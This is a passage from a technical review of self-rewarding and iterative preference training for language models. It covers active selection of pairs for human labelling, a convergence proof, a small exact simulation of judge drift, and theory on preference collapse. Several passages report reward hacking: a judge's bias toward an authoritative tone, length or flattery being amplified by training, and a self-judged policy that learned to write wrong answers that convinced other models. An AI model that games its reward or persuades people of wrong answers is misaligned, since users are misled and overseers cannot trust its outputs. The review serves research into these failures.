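The last method matched the first with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with the last method would be as useful as a billion collected with the first. This projection is a guess, because it extends the first method's curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels measured.

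The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and 100 small add-ons to the reward model each predict which answer a person would prefer in every possible pair. The system then requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. If every add-on gives the first answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and a label would add little information because the answers are probably equally good. If half of the add-ons give it a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is right. In one example, the system passed over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and picked "positive" and "Neutral."

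Continuing from the latest policy worked here, although it had failed for Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason is that the reward model never fell more than 64 labels behind the policy. Asghari and colleagues also found that earlier methods of this kind eventually collapsed. They prevented collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal, which makes all the sampled answers slightly more probable.

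Other studies disagree about which pairs to label. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, found that pairs with a small predicted difference in reward were generally better than random pairs or pairs with a large difference. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality and report equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Labelling close pairs aims to correct the model's uncertainty about which answer is better, while choosing pairs with a wide gap aims to give DPO a clearer contrast to learn from. Choosing wide gaps has a disadvantage in a self-rewarding loop that may be drifting, because the gaps would be predicted by the same judge whose errors are in question.

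The advice on timing is more consistent. Yang and colleagues recommend spending more of the budget in the early rounds. In Kim and colleagues' theory, labels are most valuable early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when the policy must be precise. They also prove that two rounds can be enough if half of the answers come from the current policy and half from a fixed set designed to cover the possibilities evenly.

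A small set of human labels can also limit the errors introduced by a larger set of machine labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verified a "gold" set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences labelled a much larger "silver" set. The developers trained the reward model on the silver set, used the gold set to find the model's errors, and looked for more data like the cases it got wrong. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, lets the reward model label new pairs each round but calibrates its scores only on pairs that people have labelled. It also restarts the reward model before each round, so errors in one round's labels don't carry over through its weights.

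None of these studies measured how many human labels per round are needed to stop a self-rewarding loop from drifting. The number needed to detect drift is easier to estimate. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of randomly chosen pairs, 100 labels are enough to estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and 1,000 labels to within about 2.5. A hundred labels a round would therefore reveal a sharp drop in the judge's accuracy but could miss the slow decline that several of the longer runs showed.

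### Biased labels and answers people can't judge

Human labels do little to prevent drift if people have the same biases as the judge. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that reducing many human values to one score favours features that reliably win approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which training then exaggerates. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove such a bias, and a judge that learns it perfectly will pass it on to the policy.

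The usual reply is that the labels only need to be less biased than the judge they correct. In the earlier example, a judge that adds 0.2 points per 100 words prefers a 400-word answer of quality 3.8 to a 200-word answer of quality 4.0. If people add 0.05 points per 100 words, they score the two answers 4.0 and 4.1 and rank them correctly. They rank them wrongly only if they add more than 0.1. Lu and colleagues make the related argument that external labels keep the reward independent of the model's own biases, which makes it harder for the model to exploit weaknesses in its own judging.

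That independence is easy to lose. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that works with images and text. Its developers had the latest reward models rank answers first to guide the human annotators, and they say this made labelling faster and more consistent. But annotators who start from the reward models' ranking may accept its mistakes, which could partly explain the greater consistency. Having some annotators work without seeing the ranking would show how much it influences the others.

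Collecting preference data is harder when people can't tell which answer is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that in fields such as medicine, each label may require an expert's careful judgment, which raises the cost and makes quality harder to maintain. Choosing the most informative pairs reduces the number of labels needed but could make each one harder to give, since people may also struggle with the pairs on which a reward model is uncertain.

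Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as answers grow more complex. They propose having an AI system explain why one answer is better and a person check the explanation. Like meta-judging, this assumes that checking a judgment is easier than making one. The experiment with critiques of exam answers partly supports that assumption.

Explanations written by a model bring a model's judgment back into the labels. If the policy writes them, training could reward it for persuading people, just as Zhou's self-judged policy learned to write wrong answers that convinced other models. Using a separate model to write the explanations would reduce this risk. Mixing in questions with known answers would show how often the explanations mislead the people who check them.

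## A convergence proof and a fully enumerated simulation

Experiments on real language models can only sample how a training loop behaves, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer a model might write. Two analyses avoid this problem by simplifying the loop. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for repeated self-rewarding training under a set of assumptions. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026), a post on Sarr's own blog, simulates a loop with 4,096 possible outputs, each of known quality. The proof seems to show that the loop corrects itself, but the simulated loop almost stops improving after one round.

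### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

The judge in the proof writes no verdicts. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Fu and colleagues use the model's plain log-probability for an answer as the reward. They defend this choice by citing experiments in which it worked better on reasoning tasks than trained reward models. CREAM also uses the log-probability but subtracts the starting model's, while Yuan and colleagues prompt the model to grade its own answers.

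In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, and a loss similar to DPO's trains the next model on the differences in reward. If the training fits these differences exactly, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

(The paper's main text weights the KL penalty by $1/\beta$ and its appendix by $\beta$. Only the appendix's version matches the loss, so the formula follows that one.)

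Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between them but keeps their order. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The table shows this for a prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
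| C | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The same training raises accuracy on this prompt from 40% to 89% if A is the right answer, and lowers it from 35% to 11% if B is.

### The bounds and the starting model

Fu and colleagues claim that a single round can fail if the model starts out unsure of its answers, that repeated rounds overcome this, and that failures become rarer as the number of training pairs grows. Failure here means the trained model gives too little probability to its own most likely answer.

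The main theorem assumes the following:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the exact solution above.
- Every prompt has a single most likely answer $y_t^*$, whose probability is at least $c$ on every prompt and in every round, including the start.
- The log-probability of that answer exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$.
- $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.

The paper measures a model's uncertainty with the *policy condition number*,

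$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right].$$

If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.4 on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 2.5. $\kappa_t$ is far larger for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and $\kappa_t$ is about 38,000.

For a single round, the paper proves a lower bound. There are problems on which any method of this kind leaves the model's top answer with at most half of the probability on a share of prompts of at least about

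$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. An unsure starting model therefore needs a great many training pairs.

For $T$ rounds, the theorem gives an upper bound. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

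The starting model's uncertainty, $\kappa_0$, appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$, $\kappa_0=50$ and $\gamma=\delta=0.5$, the bound is 0.68 after one round, 0.49 after two and 0.43 after three, and it levels off at 0.40. Quadrupling $n$ would halve this limiting value.

This is weaker evidence of recovery from a poor start than it looks. The constant $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, so $1/c$ is always at least as large as $\kappa_0$. The term that fades can therefore never exceed the term that stays, and no number of extra rounds can do more than halve the bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the influence of the starting model,

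$$T\gtrsim\frac{\log(c\kappa_0)}{\log(1+\sqrt{nc})},$$

has a numerator of zero or less, so the condition holds before training begins. Leaving the starting model out of $c$ would make the theorem much stronger, but it would then assume that the later models are confident, which is most of what it sets out to prove.

The condition on $\beta$ also means that rounds after the first add little. With 10,000 pairs and $\beta=0.01$, the exponent $1+1/\beta$ is 101, and one exact round would raise the probability of answer A from 0.40 to above 0.999. Further rounds can help only by reducing the errors that come from training on a finite sample.

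Fu and colleagues extend the result to a simple family of models whose scores are a linear function of fixed features. They say extending it to transformers, the networks behind current language models, remains a major open problem.

### What the proof counts as improvement

Nothing in these bounds refers to whether an answer is good. To see what they imply about human judgment, let $h(x)$ be the answer that people prefer. As exact training continues, the average probability of writing it approaches the share of prompts on which it was already the starting model's top answer:

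$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\pi_T(h(x)\mid x)\big]\;\to\;\Pr_x\big[y_0^*(x)=h(x)\big].$$

Suppose people prefer the model's top answer on 60% of prompts, and the model writes that answer half the time. On the other 40% of prompts, it writes people's preferred answer 30% of the time. Before training, it therefore writes the preferred answer in $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.3=42\%$ of cases, and training raises this to 60%. But if people prefer the top answer on only 30% of prompts, the figure starts at $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.3=36\%$ and falls to 30%. The theorem can hold in either case, so it doesn't limit how far the trained model ends up from human judgment.

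*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), whose framework Fu and colleagues build on, calls this kind of training *sharpening*. It acknowledges that nobody can tell in advance whether a self-reward is related to performance on a task. It relies on the success of earlier experiments as evidence that models often encode knowledge of better answers than they usually write. Sharpening can bring out this knowledge when the best answer is already the most likely one.

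Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. They describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the update formula contradicts this. If a bias towards flattery makes a flattering answer the most likely one, every round makes that answer more likely. The proof also assumes that all answers have the same number of tokens. In ordinary text, each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so the same reward would tend to favour short answers.

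### A loop with 4,096 possible outputs

Sarr's outputs are sequences of four tokens drawn from a vocabulary of eight, so there are $8^4=4{,}096$ possible sequences. A fixed function gives each sequence a true quality. The policy and the judge are two small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time. Sarr trains the judge before the loop starts until its scores partly match true quality, then keeps training it on the policy's outputs. The two networks do not share weights, so the setup closely resembles self-rewarding training but does not reproduce it exactly.

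Sarr can calculate every measure exactly because the number of outputs is small. Mean quality is the average true quality of the policy's outputs, weighted by how often it produces each one. Judge alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

Sarr ran the loop without safeguards from five random seeds. Quality rose sharply in the first round and then barely moved, and one seed got stuck at a much lower level than the others. The judge's alignment fell, fastest at the beginning. By round 3 the policy wrote nearly the same sequence every time. The judge's score for the policy's outputs kept rising to the end, so someone who saw only the loop's own records would have thought training was going well.

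| Safeguard | Mean quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| One judge update per ten policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus periodic correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Judge ensemble | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodic reset of the judge | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge anchored to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The last row is an upper limit for comparison, since no real loop has direct access to true quality. It shows that the policy could learn to write much better sequences. Slower judge updates closed about half the gap between the unprotected loop and this limit.

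### Loss of variety, then a judge with little to learn from

In Sarr's explanation, the loss of signal starts with the policy, whose answers become alike before the judge's scores do. A policy that writes one sequence 99% of the time writes something else only once in a hundred samples on average. It therefore rarely finds a better sequence, and its quality stops rising. The judge trains on almost identical outputs and gets little evidence about other sequences, so its ranking of them can drift.

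Freezing the judge kept alignment at 0.718 but raised quality by only 0.016 over no safeguard, so drift was not the main reason for the low quality. The starting judge's errors and the policy's early collapse were enough to keep quality low.

This makes the success of slower updates harder to explain. Sarr argues that they give the policy more time to explore before the judge has drifted far. But a frozen judge never drifts, so on that argument it should have done best. Occasional changes in the judge may have helped by pushing the policy away from a poor sequence before it had fully settled on it. There is some evidence for this in what happened when Sarr reset the judge to its original state at fixed intervals. Some policies then explored usefully, while others became unstable.

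Chance could also account for part of the difference. Sarr reports that the ensemble, which averaged the scores of several independently initialised judges, removed the bad outlier but did not improve on the level that the other runs reached. If that level is about 1.75, four seeds at that level and one at 0.97 would produce the unprotected loop's mean of 1.594. Slower updates would then have gained about 0.16 over a typical unprotected run, instead of the 0.32 they gained over the mean.

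Sarr reports the best result for each method, which also makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. The settings tried were updating the judge once every two, five or ten policy updates, using ensembles of three or five judges, and resetting every three or five rounds. Picking the best of three equally good settings raises the expected result by about 0.85 standard errors, even if none of them helps. Without the correction, the slowest schedule tried was one judge update every ten policy updates, so the best schedule could be slower still.

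The correction step retrains the judge on a held-out sample with true quality scores, which a self-rewarding loop does not have. Sarr calls the step a toy version of meta-rewarding, but a meta-judge has no outside labels, so the step is closer to adding a small batch of reliable human labels. The best setting used a 5% sample, or about 205 sequences if Sarr drew it from the full set, and quality was only 0.065 higher than with slower updates alone.

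The case for slower updates seems to conflict with the labelling experiment of Asghari and colleagues, where a reward model updated after every 64 labels worked very well. The difference is probably that their labels came from a separate model that stood in for people, so each update brought the reward model closer to that standard. When a judge learns from the loop, each update can also move it further from true quality. Sarr's anchored judge fits this explanation, since continual correction towards true quality gave the best result.

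A self-rewarding language model can't update its judge more slowly than its policy, because they are the same network. Developers could get a similar effect by keeping an older copy as the judge and replacing it every few rounds. Sarr's simulation is a reason to test this on language models, but not evidence that it would work there. The simulation has no prompts or language and covers one small type of network.

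Even the timing of the ceiling may not transfer. *The Path Forward*, Sarr's earlier essay on training with AI feedback, describes a ceiling after three or four iterations, while the simulated loop reached its ceiling after one. Sarr guesses that a policy with so few outputs loses variety sooner.

### Why the two analyses point in different directions

Concentrating probability on one sequence counts as success in the proof but is a warning sign in the simulation. By round 3, Sarr's unprotected policy gave almost all of its probability to one sequence. Its condition number would have been close to 1, the best possible value, and it would have met the proof's criterion for almost any $\delta$, but its true quality was well below the anchored loop's.

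An error in the proof's appendix hides this difference. The appendix treats a growing condition number as the sign of a collapse in which the model becomes narrow and overconfident. But by the paper's definition, a large condition number means the model has low confidence. The number falls as the model narrows, so keeping it small does nothing to prevent a loss of variety.

Another difference is that Sarr's judge starts with some information about true quality, which probably explains the early gain, and it can lose that information as it trains. The reward in the proof depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so it has no outside information to lose. If Sarr's policy trained on that reward, it would settle on whichever sequence was most probable at the start, however poor.

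The two results are compatible, because a loop can become steadily more certain, as the proof describes, while it stops getting better, as in the simulation. As in the simulation, the judge in the original loop of Yuan and colleagues began with outside information, which in their case was human rankings.

### Collapse when the labels are correct

Other recent theory shows that a loop can go wrong even when its judge learns from accurate labels. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study iterated RLHF, where each round's new labels fall mostly on the kinds of answer that the policy has started to write. The policy's answers therefore influence what the reward model learns next, and ordinary training ignores this influence. The researchers prove that a far-sighted policy would add a correction to the reward. In a simplified form,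 the correction is

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $U$ is true quality, and the last factor measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's weights $\phi$. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones.

In a simulation with known quality, the ordinary policy first approached the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. The correction had access to $U$ in that simulation, but Gauthier and colleagues also devised a version that needs only the change in an answer's score when the reward model is retrained. If the score falls from 4.6 to 4.3, for example, the answer was probably overrated.

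They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a frozen copy of a similar model supplying the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared each trained model's answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions with those of an ordinary policy. The version that used the true preferences won 440 comparisons and lost 256. The version without them had a much smaller advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

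The second version would be risky in a self-rewarding loop because it assumes that retraining moves scores towards the truth. If a judge's length bonus doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 points per 100 words, the score of a 400-word answer rises by 0.8 points. Under the correction, this increase would count as evidence that the original score was too low.

Variety can also disappear without any error in the labels, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They analyse IPO, a relative of DPO. In the notation used here, its exact solution is

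$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,w(y)/\beta},$$

where $w(y)$ is the share of comparisons that answer $y$ wins against the sampled answers. Suppose there are two answers, and people prefer A to B 60% of the time. A's win rate is then 0.1 higher than B's, whatever the mix of samples. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference fixed at 50–50, the policy writes A 73% of the time after any number of rounds. If each round resets the reference, the gains compound, as they did with DPO, and A's share passes 99% after five rounds. The loop turns a mild majority preference into near-certainty, and a taste shared by 40% of people almost vanishes from the output.

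When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the policy produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. C then has the highest win rate, at 56%, because most comparisons are against A. Training therefore makes C more common, which raises B's win rate. Chen, He and colleagues prove that such training can keep oscillating when updates are large and most samples come from the latest policy, and they identify settings that guarantee stability.

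The convergence proof for SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), a related algorithm that trains a model on preferences between its own new answers, also needed an added restraint. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, found that SAIL's original objective lacks a property that would guarantee a single best solution. They added a reverse KL penalty and proved that training then converges to the best value of the new objective, as long as the model's parameters stay within a bounded region. As with the proof of Fu and colleagues, how useful this result is depends on how good the objective is.

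*The Alignment Game* (2025) models the long-run effects of repeated selection by people. In its model, a system retrains on outputs that have passed two filters, one run by the model's owner and one by the public. Depending on how far the owner's and the public's preferences agree, the system collapses onto a consensus, compromises on outputs that both value, or refines its outputs in a way that treats the two sides unequally. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* cites earlier work in which human selection steered a self-training model towards what people wanted, but notes that such analyses cover a model that trains only on its own outputs. In practice, models also train on text written by other models.
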